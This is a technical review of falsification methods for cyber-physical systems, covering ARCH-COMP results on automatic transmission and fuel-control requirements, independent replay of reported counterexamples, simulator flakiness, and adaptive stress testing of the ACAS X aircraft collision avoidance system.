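LLM-Falsifier had mixed results on the gear requirements. In the free input format, it found a violation of AT52 after 1.3 simulations on average and of AT53 after 2.3, but it found none of AT51 or AT54 in ten runs of 100 simulations each. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failures to the plateaus, but AT52 and AT53 have plateaus too. Those two are easier because violations are common. Random search needed only 4.1 simulations to find one for AT52 and 18.6 for AT53. It found one violation of AT51 in about 14,400 simulations and three of AT54 in about 13,300, so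 it would most likely have found nothing either in the 1,000 simulations that LLM-Falsifier ran on each.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues first gave the smaller gpt-5-nano a prompt with the signal names and the requirement. They then added sampled output values, and after that the "critical time", the moment that determines the robustness value. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of simulations in those runs.

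| Requirement | Numbers only | With names | With outputs | With critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| AT6b (speed limit at low engine speed) | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| AT52 (staying in second gear) | 10 (7.3) | 10 (8.7) | 10 (4.6) | 10 (6.5) |
| AT53 (staying in third gear) | 10 (7.1) | 10 (6.7) | 10 (7.7) | 10 (6.8) |
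| AT51 and AT54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CC5 (gaps in a line of cars) | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |

A language model can work out how to break a speed limit from the names "throttle" and "speed" alone. On AT6b, which needs a balance between road speed and engine speed, the output values helped more than the names. Neither the names nor the output values made much difference to the gear requirements, and on CC5 the names made the search worse.

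The critical time is also of little use when the score is flat. When several moments tie for the lowest score, the tool reports the earliest. In a passing run of AT51 every moment can tie, so the prompt gives the start of the run as the critical time, whatever the car did later. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest telling the model how engine speed determines the gear, which would let it reason about gear changes without relying on the score.

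Although AT51 and AT54 are hard for some methods, FReaK, which took part in the 2025 contest, broke them in all ten runs, after 8.7 and 2.4 simulations on average. It fits a linear model to simulation data and uses it to calculate which input comes closest to a violation. A linear model can predict a fractional gear such as 1.7, so its score may slope where the real car's score is flat.

### Hand-written scores and the choice of inputs

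Khandait and colleagues report that in the 2026 contest, ATheNA's team gave robustness a weight of 0.5 on AT52 and 0.4 on AT53, relative to the team's hand-written scores. On AT51 and AT54, the team gave robustness zero weight and relied entirely on the hand-written scores.

These scores describe the inputs, not how close the car came to breaking the rule. For AT51, the score improves as the first three throttle settings approach 35%, 0% and 50% and as the braking gets heavier. For AT54, it improves when the throttle settings form an upward arc and the brake settings form a downward one. Because the team found these patterns by reverse-engineering the model, the search mostly fills in the details of a failure that an engineer already had in mind. The AT51 pattern also combines heavy braking with an open throttle, which few drivers would do.

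The hand-written scores had mixed results. In the free format, ATheNA broke AT51 in five of ten runs and random search broke it in one, but on AT54 ATheNA never succeeded and random search succeeded three times. Ten runs are too few to be sure of either difference. In the fixed format, both always succeeded, but ATheNA needed more simulations than random search, with 85.9 against 20.5 on AT51 and 119.0 against 47.9 on AT54.

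The input format mattered far more than the score. About one random input in 20 breaks AT51 in the fixed format, and roughly one in 14,400 does in the free format. The second figure is based on a single success, but the rates clearly differ by a factor of hundreds. Within the fixed format, every method broke AT51 in all ten runs, and the averages ranged only from 10.1 to 85.9 simulations.

This also bears on LLM-Falsifier's failures, because it used smooth curves in the free format. GLLMPro, another tool that uses a language model to propose inputs, used the fixed format and found violations of both AT51 and AT54 in every run, but it needed 36.4 and 161 simulations respectively, more than random search did.

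### Requirements that hold because nothing happened

A run in which the car never shifts into first gear satisfies AT51 vacuously, because the rule applies only after such a shift. The run scores as well as one in which the car shifts into first gear and stays there long enough, but it is no evidence that the car would stay that long.

Any requirement of the form "if trigger, then response" can have this problem, even when some of its signals are continuous. One of Eddeland and colleagues' requirements limits engine speed only while the car is in fourth gear with the throttle between 45 and 50. If the engine exceeds the limit in another gear, the ordinary robustness score at that moment measures only how far the trigger is from being true. At the harder of two limits, searches guided by this score found no violation in any of 20 attempts, and neither did searches with a constant score.

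The additive rule, whose score reflects both margins, succeeded in 19. Multiplying the trigger's margin by a constant also tends to make the optimiser bring about the trigger first and then search for a failure in the response.

Vacuity-aware falsification, which Dokhanchi and colleagues proposed in 2017, first looks for runs in which the trigger occurs and then, starting from those, for one in which the response fails. On AT51, this would keep the search from using up its runs on cars that never shift into first gear. It would not help with the second step, because stays in first gear of 20 seconds and 2.6 seconds would still score the same.

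Interface-aware STL, introduced by Ferrère and colleagues in 2019, labels each signal as an input or an output of the system. It measures separately how close the inputs come to making the requirement apply and how close the outputs come to breaking it. If the throttle stays at 80 throughout a run, the fourth-gear requirement holds whatever the engine does, so a tester should not count the run as evidence about the engine. This distinction helps little with AT51 to AT54, because their trigger and response both concern the gear, which is an output.

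### Giving credit for time

The gear trace does contain a graded quantity, the length of each stay in a gear. Donzé and Maler's time robustness measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes, so it would distinguish a stay of 2.6 seconds from one of 20. Akazaki and Hasuo add averaged versions of "always" and "eventually" to STL, which brings time into the ordinary score.

For "always", the averaged operator considers every possible end point of the time window, from a to b, and takes the mean of the resulting scores:

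1/(b − a) × ∫ ρ⁺(always φ, from a to τ) dτ, for τ from a to b

Here ρ⁺ is the robustness if it is positive and zero otherwise. Akazaki and Hasuo keep positive and negative values in separate scores because the two could cancel out in an average, and a positive result would then no longer prove that the requirement holds.

Akazaki and Hasuo use the operator to turn "stay in gear for T seconds" into "stay for T seconds, and preferably for longer". For AT51, the preferred stay could be 5 seconds. If the car leaves first gear after s seconds, where s is between 2.5 and 5, the averaged part equals (s − 2.5) / 2.5. A stay of 4 seconds scores 0.6 and a stay of 2.6 seconds scores 0.04, so the search can follow falling scores towards a violation. They prove that the refined requirement fails only if the original fails or holds with no time to spare.

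They tested the refinement on the transmission model with S-TaLiRo, an established falsification program, allowing up to 1,000 simulations per attempt. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations per attempt, including failed attempts.

| Requirement | Ordinary score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| no fourth gear in the first 4 s | 0 (1,000) | 17 (570.1) |
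| no fourth gear in the first 5 s | 18 (449.0) | 20 (107.5) |
| at some point, third gear for 1 s | 14 (556.1) | 20 (105.1) |
| after any shift, same gear for 0.8 s | 2 (972.5) | 12 (561.1) |
| after any shift, same gear for 1 s | 19 (356.8) | 20 (93.1) |
| after any shift, same gear for 2 s | 20 (27.4) | 20 (42.7) |

The last three rows come closest to AT51 to AT54. Averaging helped most when violations were rare and slowed the search slightly when they were common. On a requirement that combines limits on road speed and engine speed, where ordinary robustness already varies, each score succeeded 12 times out of 20 at the harder setting. The extra computation was modest. For the rule about staying in gear for 0.8 seconds, it raised the time for each simulation and its scoring from about 0.4 seconds to 0.6.

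Part of the plateau remains, because a car that never shifts into first gear still scores 1 on the refined AT51, as does one that stays in first for 5 seconds or more. The tester has to choose the length of the preferred stay, and a longer one would extend the slope but make it gentler.

### A reward at every step

An optimiser that proposes a whole input at once gets a single score when the run ends. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a search that gets feedback during the run. An agent chooses the input for the next short interval, the simulator advances by that interval, and the agent receives the car's new state and a reward. After each complete run, the program checks whether the car violated the requirement and starts another run if it didn't.

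The reward has to be informative before the run ends, but ordinary robustness often isn't. Suppose the speed limit is 120 and the car reaches 115 after five seconds. The robustness of the run so far stays at 5 until the car exceeds 115, whether it is doing 60 or 110. Causation monitoring instead measures how much the current moment contributes to a violation. In this example, that is the current margin, which is 60 at a speed of 60 and 10 at 110.

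*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) introduced two such monitors, one that returns true or false and one that returns a number. *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses causation rewards for the opposite task, training a controller to satisfy an STL requirement.

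CRLFal, which Gon, Kundu and Ray entered in the 2026 contest, uses two neural networks to find violations. The actor chooses the next throttle and brake settings from the car's current state, and the critic estimates how much reward those settings will eventually bring. After each step, a causation monitor scores the run so far, and that score becomes the reward.

Causation monitoring can add information about timing. If the reward changes at the step when the car leaves a gear, the networks can learn which states and pedal settings lead to a gear change. The reward still can't measure how close the car came to shifting, because the gear is still a discrete value.

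CRLFal ran only in the fixed format. Khandait and colleagues copied its figures into their free-format results, where comparing it with random search would make its advantage on AT51 look very large. In the fixed format, CRLFal and random search both succeeded in every run. The table gives the mean number of simulations, with the median in brackets.

| Requirement | Random baseline | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|
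| AT51 | 20.5 (16) | 40.7 (36) |
| AT52 | 74.1 (65) | 13.2 (4.5) |
| AT53 | 1.5 (1) | 13 (5) |
| AT54 | 47.9 (42) | 23.3 (24) |

CRLFal was clearly faster on AT52 and clearly slower on AT53, where about two in three random inputs are already counterexamples. With only ten runs each, the differences on AT51 and AT54 could be due to chance. The contest did not include a version of CRLFal with an ordinary robustness reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain on AT52 came from causation monitoring rather than from choosing inputs step by step. ARIsTEO, which applies ordinary robustness to a fast approximation of the car, needed only 8.5 simulations on AT52.

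## Counterexamples that fail an independent check

The success counts in the ARCH-COMP tables come from the teams, which run their own tools on their own machines. Since 2021 the organisers have collected the inputs behind those counts and replayed them on a reference copy of each model. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) describe the first round in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*. They were looking for honest mistakes and found many, but saw no sign of cheating.

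### What the checker tests

For each run, a team submits the starting conditions, the input signal, its own verdict and, if it has one, the robustness value. The checker, which the organisers built into a competing tool called FalStar, then does three things:

- It confirms that the inputs stay within the model's permitted ranges.
- It simulates the reference model on the input and decides whether the run breaks the requirement.
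- It compares the team's robustness value with the verdict, since a counterexample should score below zero.

Khandait and colleagues list the same three checks for 2026. Neither list covers the shape of the signal, which Ernst and colleagues left out because it is hard to check automatically. AT51 is hundreds of times easier to break with inputs that jump than with smoother ones, so a signal in the wrong format could make a hard problem easy and still pass all three checks.

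In 2021, Ernst and colleagues also had the checker accept slightly positive scores for reported counterexamples, because small numerical differences were so common. For AT1, which has a speed limit of 120, the tolerance was 1.2. The checker would therefore have confirmed the earlier near miss, with its robustness of +0.4, if a tool had reported it as a failure. Khandait and colleagues give no tolerances for 2026.

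### What the first year uncovered

Some of the errors were clerical. Breach's team had copied one requirement incorrectly, so both counterexamples it submitted for that requirement failed. A file in the shared repository listed the transmission model's maximum brake value as 350 instead of 325. Some early results on AT51 to AT54 were wrong because of how gears were converted to robustness values.

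At first, the checker itself rejected correct results from other tools because it had inherited the wrong time bounds and input settings that FalStar had used for AT6c in earlier years.

Numerical error varied widely between models. When FalStar's team replayed its own results, the difference was usually exactly zero, and changing the MATLAB version moved some values by less than a billionth. Another tool, falsify, did much worse on AFC, a model of an engine's fuel controller. The requirements AFC27, AFC29 and AFC33 limit the error in the air-fuel ratio to 0.008 or 0.007, but falsify's results were off by about 0.015 on average. The checker confirmed 33 of falsify's 50 counterexamples to AFC27, 22 of 50 to AFC29 and none of 50 to AFC33. Ernst and colleagues did not have time to find the cause. They point out that the model's equations are stiff (some quantities change much faster than others),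 which makes accurate simulation difficult and lets small differences grow.

The table gives some of the largest mismatches from 2021 to 2026, and a few smaller ones with a known cause.

| Tool and requirement | Year | Reported | Validated | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalCAuN, AT6a | 2021 | 46 | 12 | behaviour between samples ignored |
| FalCAuN, AT6b | 2021 | 49 | 0 | the same |
| Breach, CCx | 2021 | 2 | 0 | requirement copied wrongly |
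| falsify, AFC33 | 2021 | 50 | 0 | unresolved |
| ForeSee, CC4 | 2021 | 17 | 0 | unresolved |
| ARIsTEO, AFC27 | 2025 | 10 | 7 | rounding in the results file |
| ATheNA, AFC27 | 2025 | 9 | 7 | the same |
| FlexiFal, AFC27 | 2026 | 10 | 8 | none given |
| Part-X, AFC27 | 2026 | 10 | 0 | none given |
| Part-X, AFC29 | 2026 | 10 | 0 | none given |

These are exceptions. In 2026 the checker confirmed every AT6b counterexample from the random baseline and from the six tools compared earlier on that requirement. But the checker doesn't yet cover every model, and a dash in the contest's tables can mean that nobody managed to run the check.

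### Failures that exist only at the sample points

FalCAuN's rejected counterexamples are the clearest spurious failures in the contest. The tool samples the system's outputs at fixed intervals, records only which side of each threshold they are on, and learns a finite-state machine that reproduces the resulting sequences. In the 2026 set-up, the intervals are two seconds for the transmission model and five seconds for CC, a model of five cars in a line. By default, FalCAuN ignores anything that happens between samples.

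With a plain speed limit, sampling can only hide a failure, because the car might exceed the limit between samples. But when a requirement is that something must happen, sampling can miss it and report a false failure. CC4 requires that in every 30-second window, the gap between the last two cars stays at 8 or more for five seconds at some point. Suppose the gap is that wide only between 12 and 18 seconds, which is long enough to satisfy the requirement. FalCAuN samples the gap at 10, 15 and 20 seconds and finds it wide enough only at 15. It needs two such samples in a row, so it counts the window as a violation.

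AT6b contains a less obvious "must happen" condition. It limits road speed only if engine speed stays under 3,000 rpm, so a run also satisfies it if the engine reaches 3,000 rpm at some point. If the engine does so only between samples, FalCAuN can report a false violation.

Ernst and colleagues found that FalCAuN's counterexamples to the AT6 requirements had an average robustness of about +18 on replay. They treat these as near misses and consider them useful as evidence that a design has too little margin. How near they were depends on the unit. A run in which the engine goes 18 rpm over its limit only just avoids being a violation, while one in which the car stays 18 below a speed of 50 is far from a violation. The robustness of AT6b combines rpm and speed, so the average alone doesn't show how near the misses were.

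The pattern continued for two more years. Ernst (2022), in *ARCH-COMP 2022*, and Menghi (2023), in *ARCH-COMP 2023*, each list ten reported counterexamples to AT6b and ten to AT6c, none of them confirmed. FalCAuN can now record the highest and lowest values between samples, which removes the error unless the formula nests one temporal operator inside another. In 2026 it reported no counterexamples to AT6b. CC4 nests its temporal operators, and the checker still failed to confirm FalCAuN's results on it.

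### Real failures that the checker rejected

AFC27 allows throttle angles below 61.2 degrees but not 61.2 itself. ARIsTEO and ATheNA found counterexamples with the throttle very slightly below that limit. The results file stores only a few decimal places to keep its size down, so the export rounded those values up to 61.2 and the checker rejected them as out of range. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, concluded that the teams and the checker were both right and that the file format caused the rejections. The 2026 report repeats the explanation without new counts. Guided searches are more likely to hit this problem than random ones, because optimisers often push inputs right up to their limits, where uniform draws rarely land.

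The checker rejected failures that the same two tools found in a neural-network controller that levitates a magnet. In 2025 the organisers inspected these failures by hand and found them genuine. The participant who had written the checker was no longer taking part, and nobody had time to debug it.

Part-X's zeros are harder to interpret. Khandait and colleagues do not explain them, and they date back at least to Ernst's 2022 report, which has the same rows with the same simulation averages. Part-X estimates that more than half of all permitted inputs break AFC27, whereas random search found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations. Both results can hardly be true of the same model and requirement. Part-X probably ran a set-up that differed from the reference, in which case its counterexamples may be real failures of that set-up but not of AFC27 as the contest defines it. ConBO-LS,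 from the same toolbox, had all ten of its AFC27 counterexamples confirmed.

Some rejections have disappeared from later results. Part-X's results on AT1 have the same mean and median in 2022 and 2026, which suggests that they come from the same runs, but the number confirmed rose from nine to ten. ForeSee's 2021 mismatches also remain partly unexplained. Ernst and colleagues suspected its QB-robustness score, but acknowledged that a sound version of that score should never produce a false violation. A single validated count is therefore weak evidence about a tool until someone has found the cause of the mismatch.

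### Why a guided search ends near zero

Most of these tools stop at the first negative score. A search that lowers robustness gradually therefore tends to report a run that scores only slightly below zero, even if a few more simulations would have produced a clearer failure. The full-throttle counterexample to AT1, for instance, has a robustness of only about −0.2, so the theorem of Fainekos and Pappas guarantees the same verdict on replay only if the new speed trace stays within about 0.2 of the old one throughout. With a robustness of −10, the guarantee would hold even if the traces differed by almost 10.

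A change of MATLAB version would not normally cause a difference of 0.2, judging by FalStar's results, but joining the control points differently might. In the earlier near miss on AT1, the curve between two control points lowered the peak speed by 0.6. A checker that joined the points with straight lines instead could easily shift the peak of such a run by more than 0.2. Ernst and colleagues had trouble of this kind because teams had sampled their input signals in different ways, and the checker's interpolation settings had to match each tool's. Submitting finely sampled signals solved many of the problems for one tool.

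The choice of requirements adds to the effect, because the contest sets limits that can be violated but makes violations fairly hard to find, which tends to make them shallow. Full throttle without braking presumably brings the car close to the highest speed it can reach in 20 seconds, so there may be no AT1 counterexample much deeper than −0.2.

This argument is based on how the searches work, not on measurements. The contest's tables give the number of successes and simulations but not how far below zero the counterexamples lie. Comparing the margins of counterexamples found by guided and random searches for the same requirement would test the argument, since random search does not favour scores near the threshold.

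A cautious tester could keep searching until the score falls below, say, −1. That would protect against small numerical errors, but on AT1 the tester would probably find nothing to report. The contest's 2021 tolerance instead allowed some passes to count as failures, to avoid rejecting real failures.

### Searching a substitute for the simulator

Some tools have to check their own counterexamples because they search a cheap approximation of the system. ARIsTEO, which targets models that take hours to simulate, works as follows:

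1. It runs the real model once and fits a simple formula that predicts each output from recent outputs and inputs.
2. It searches this substitute for a violation, using up to 1,500 cheap simulations.
3. It replays the violation on the real model.
4. If the real model also fails, ARIsTEO reports the input. If not, it adds the new data, refits the substitute and searches again.

The replay is essential because a search for the lowest predicted score favours inputs for which the prediction is too low. A jailbreak search can similarly favour replies that a harm grader wrongly flags. With the replay, such errors waste simulations but aren't reported to the user as failures.

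In the 2021 results on AT6b, ARIsTEO and FalCAuN, which both search a learned approximation, each reported 49 counterexamples in 50 attempts. The checker confirmed all of ARIsTEO's and none of FalCAuN's. FalCAuN also runs the real model, but it judges those runs by the same coarse samples it used to learn the approximation, so it cannot detect what the samples leave out.

A poor substitute model can still make a search fail. Like ARIsTEO, FReaK alternates between searching a substitute model and correcting it, but its linear model is more elaborate. In the 2025 contest, ARIsTEO never broke AT1, while FReaK broke it in all ten runs, after 4.8 simulations on average, and the checker confirmed every counterexample.

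NNFal, described in Menghi's 2023 report, handles spurious failures differently. It substitutes a neural network for the real model and searches for counterexamples with methods designed to fool image classifiers and similar networks. If the real model doesn't reproduce a counterexample, NNFal adds a constraint that rules it out and searches again. This is quicker than retraining, but it doesn't correct the network error that produced the spurious counterexample. NNFal's published counts also leave out the simulations that produced its training data, so its average of 1.5 simulations on AT1, based on only two successes, is a poor measure of the total number it needs.

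A substitute can also be written by hand rather than learned. The team behind zlscheck, a tool in the 2021 contest, rewrote every model in another programming language so that the tool could calculate how the score changes with each input. The team then replayed each counterexample on the original model and discarded those that failed this check.

### When the simulator itself won't repeat a run

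A replay is a good test only if the same input always leads to the same behaviour. Many driving simulators do not meet this condition. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that runs of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, varied significantly even when they started from identical conditions. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) lists the same problem and adds that CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed in the scene. As a result, a tester may not notice that a rerun had different traffic.

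Some of the variation between identical runs comes from the simulator and some from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as causes. It also describes an elevator system whose simulator is deterministic but whose dispatching software uses a randomised search, so the same passengers can get different elevators. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs of an identical driving simulation gave varying results even without added sensor noise. It attributes the variation to software components that run out of step with one another and to a non-deterministic solver in the car's motion controller.

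Estimates of how often this changes a test's outcome differ widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated tests were flaky (their outcome varied between identical runs), depending on how failure was defined. A study by Osikowicz and colleagues, as summarised in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. The studies used different test sets, and "potentially flaky" is a looser category, so the higher figure doesn't show that the problem has grown.

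The share of search-found failures that disappear on replay is a different quantity from either figure, and could well be higher. Suppose a car in one scenario stops on average 0.3 metres short of a forbidden zone, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres between identical runs. If the variation follows a bell curve, the car enters the zone in about 16% of runs. A search that tries 100 such scenarios once each will report around 16 failures, and about 84% of those will pass when somebody reruns them, because the search picked out the unlucky runs. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), which used guided search on Baidu's Apollo driving software, found that many of its failures were not completely reproducible, but it gives no rate.

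A failure that occurs in one run out of six may still be real. If the driving software causes the variation, the same failure could happen on the road, whereas a delay caused by an overloaded test computer is little evidence about the car. The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, which keeps a dataset clean but can remove real intermittent failures. Running each reported failure several times and giving the fraction of runs that fail would keep that information but would require more simulations.

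Rerunning a test in the same simulator won't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows one lane-keeping system on the same road in three simulators. The car reached its destination in all three but drove quite differently in each, and the run counted as a failure in Donkey and BeamNG but not in Udacity. Counting only failures that occur in several simulators would filter out some that are caused by the quirks of one simulator. It would also discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces, and it would not catch an error that the simulators share.

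## Aircraft collision avoidance: miss distance weighed against likelihood

A failure that recurs in every replay can still be of little use to engineers if it depends on events that would hardly ever happen together. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the test car's lane too late for any driving system to avoid the crash. Adaptive stress testing is meant to filter out such findings by looking for the most probable run that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account.

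They developed it on prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large aircraft must carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and issue an advisory some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, telling the pilot to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical rate. ACAS X has since become an accepted international standard, but TCAS was still mandated when Katz, Moss and colleagues reviewed the field in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). They put the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours.

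### The search as a series of decisions

The simulator contains the collision avoidance system and a statistical model of everything random around it, such as what the pilots intend to do. At each step, which lasts one second in the aircraft experiments, the search program picks a disturbance (one set of values for the random quantities). The simulator then advances one step and returns the disturbance's probability, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The likelihood of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The aim is to find the most likely run that ends in a failure.

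The program adds up a reward over the run:

| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| each step before the end | log of the step's probability |
| end of a run with a failure | R, a fixed bonus of zero or more |
| end of a run without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the first row gives more likely runs a higher score. The third row is the dense score. More severe failures don't score higher than mild ones, so once the search has found a failure, it can improve the total only by finding a more likely one.

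The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not read or set, so Lee and colleagues controlled only the seed of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds reproduces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. Like ForeSee, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, but each branch is a seed, and the search finishes each new run with random seeds. It also limits how fast the tree widens, so that after 100 visits to a point it has tried at most about 25 different seeds there.

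Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the program cannot make a promising turn slightly sharper. It can only choose among disturbances the simulator has already drawn, or draw new ones. The program therefore uses the reward mainly to decide which branches to revisit.

### When the reward misleads

Suppose the search has found a failing run with a log-likelihood of −40 and a harmless one with −10. The failing run scores −40 + R and the harmless one −10 − d, so the failure ranks higher only if

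d + R > 30

With R at zero, a common choice, the penalty on the harmless run has to exceed 30. A difference of 30 in natural logarithms means that the harmless run is about ten trillion times more likely. A log-likelihood of −40 is not extreme, since one of the near mid-air collisions that Lee and colleagues describe has a value of −39.8.

The penalty shrinks as a run gets closer to failure, so the runs most likely to outscore a real failure are ordinary near misses. A harmless run with a penalty of 5 scores −15, which easily beats the failure's −40. Lee and colleagues say that the gap between R and −d must be large enough, but they also give a derivation that seems to show the reward is equivalent to the original aim. Its last step replaces the sum of logarithms with a product and leaves the bonus and penalty unchanged, which is not valid in general, so the equivalence still depends on the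 size of the gap.

The unit of distance can determine whether the gap is large enough. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so a run without one has a miss distance of at least 100 feet. The smallest possible penalty is 100 in feet, which is ample in this example, and 30.5 in metres, which is barely enough. In nautical miles it is 0.016, which is too small, so the search would return the harmless run. The published plots use feet.

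A constant penalty removes this dependence. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a general version in which a run without a failure can score −α − β × distance. A large α ensures that any failure scores higher than any pass, while β controls how strongly distance affects the ranking of passes. The paper describes the ACAS X reward as having an infinite α and no distance term, which differs from the 2018 account. With an infinite α, all runs without a failure score the same, so the reward only separates failures from passes.

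Without a distance term, a large α may also lead the search towards uneventful runs until it finds a failure, because the search is rewarded for likely steps. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely events.

Weighting miss distance too heavily causes the opposite error. For example, suppose one harmless run has a log-likelihood of −60 and a miss distance of 110 feet, and another has −12 and 150 feet. If each foot subtracts one point, they score −170 and −162, and the likelier run ranks first. If each foot subtracts ten points, they score −1,160 and −1,512, and the first run ranks higher even though it is nearly 10²¹ times less likely. The search then uses its simulations on variations of that run, and any failure it finds there will probably depend on the same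 improbable events. It could still replace that failure with a likelier one, but only if it has enough simulations left to explore elsewhere.

Even when weighted correctly, miss distance is a rough guide to how close a flight came to failure. Lee and colleagues use the straight-line distance at closest approach, which treats a foot of altitude like a foot of horizontal separation. But two aircraft that pass 450 feet apart at the same altitude have had a near mid-air collision, while two that pass 120 feet apart, one directly above the other, have not. A level pass at 510 feet is about 10 feet from counting as a failure and the vertical pass at 120 feet is 20 feet away, yet the level pass receives more than four times the penalty.

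### What the search found in ACAS X

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions and the pilots' intended manoeuvres from a model based on radar records of US airspace. They chose starts likely to lead to trouble. The pilots' manoeuvres were the only random element. Sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed every advisory perfectly, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

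The search ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting situations and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft flying towards a common point, it ran 1,000 simulations from each of 100 starting situations and found a near mid-air collision from 25. These rates show how often the search succeeded from dangerous starting situations, not the risk in ordinary flight.

Lee and colleagues sorted the two-aircraft failures by hand and found that most had more than one cause. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory, so a pilot who then climbed as instructed was below the other aircraft and moving towards it. Others involved fast turns combined with fast climbs or descents, pilots who first manoeuvred against the advisory, or a level aircraft that suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to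 pass.

The most useful finding probably came from the three-aircraft encounters. The systems on each pair of aircraft agree which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while the other two avoid it. In some of the failures, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so none gained vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this weakness, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

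The table gives the likelihood of some of the published examples, including two from the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS described below.

| Encounter | Near collision after | Probability density | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| crossing in altitude during the pilot's delay | 36 s | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −39.8 |
| fast turn by one aircraft, fast descent by the other | 48 s | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | −37.3 |
| three aircraft with conflicting messages | 38 s | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | −14.4 |
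| three aircraft with little room to manoeuvre | 39 s | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −36.8 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not: turn with fast climb | 45 s | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | −8.2 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not: three altitude crossings | 40 s | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | −20.3 |

These figures are a weak guide to how often such encounters happen. They are densities, so their size depends on the units for turn and climb rates, and a shorter run multiplies fewer densities together. They also leave out how likely the starting position was. The turn with a fast climb has by far the highest density in the table, but Lee and colleagues call that kind of manoeuvre "operationally very rare".

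A search for likely failures also favours events whose probability the statistical model overestimates. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sudden vertical manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it issues an advisory, which makes such manoeuvres less likely, but the simulator leaves out the effect of those warnings.

Some testers write plausibility into the reward by hand. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests a ship's collision avoidance system by steering other ships towards the ship. The reward encourages interception and discourages abrupt changes of course. This makes the other ships' courses more believable, but a real crew might still never sail them.

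Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with random sampling on 100 starting situations with two aircraft, giving both methods the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none. The method as a whole therefore worked better than random sampling within the time tested, but the comparison does not show how much the distance term contributed.

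Random sampling is more productive over millions of different starts. Lee and colleagues quote FAA results from about six million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 5,700 with ACAS X and one in 4,600 with TCAS. The comparison shows which system is safer overall, but not which encounters the safer system handles worse.

### Failures of one system but not the other

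*Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, extended the method to find those encounters. The extended method runs two simulators on the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with the baseline. The first simulator contributes the usual failure bonus or distance penalty to the reward. The second contributes the same terms with the signs reversed, so a failure subtracts R and a miss distance is added. The reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both runs.

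In this version, the distance term can make a run without a failure outrank a run with one. Suppose ACAS X keeps two aircraft 600 feet apart and TCAS keeps them 5,000 feet apart. Neither system has failed, but the difference in distance adds 4,400 points. If ACAS X fails in another encounter while TCAS keeps the aircraft 800 feet apart, that run earns 800 points plus the failure bonus, R. At equal likelihood, the failure ranks first only if R exceeds 3,600, so a bonus of zero doesn't work here, although it can in the ordinary version.

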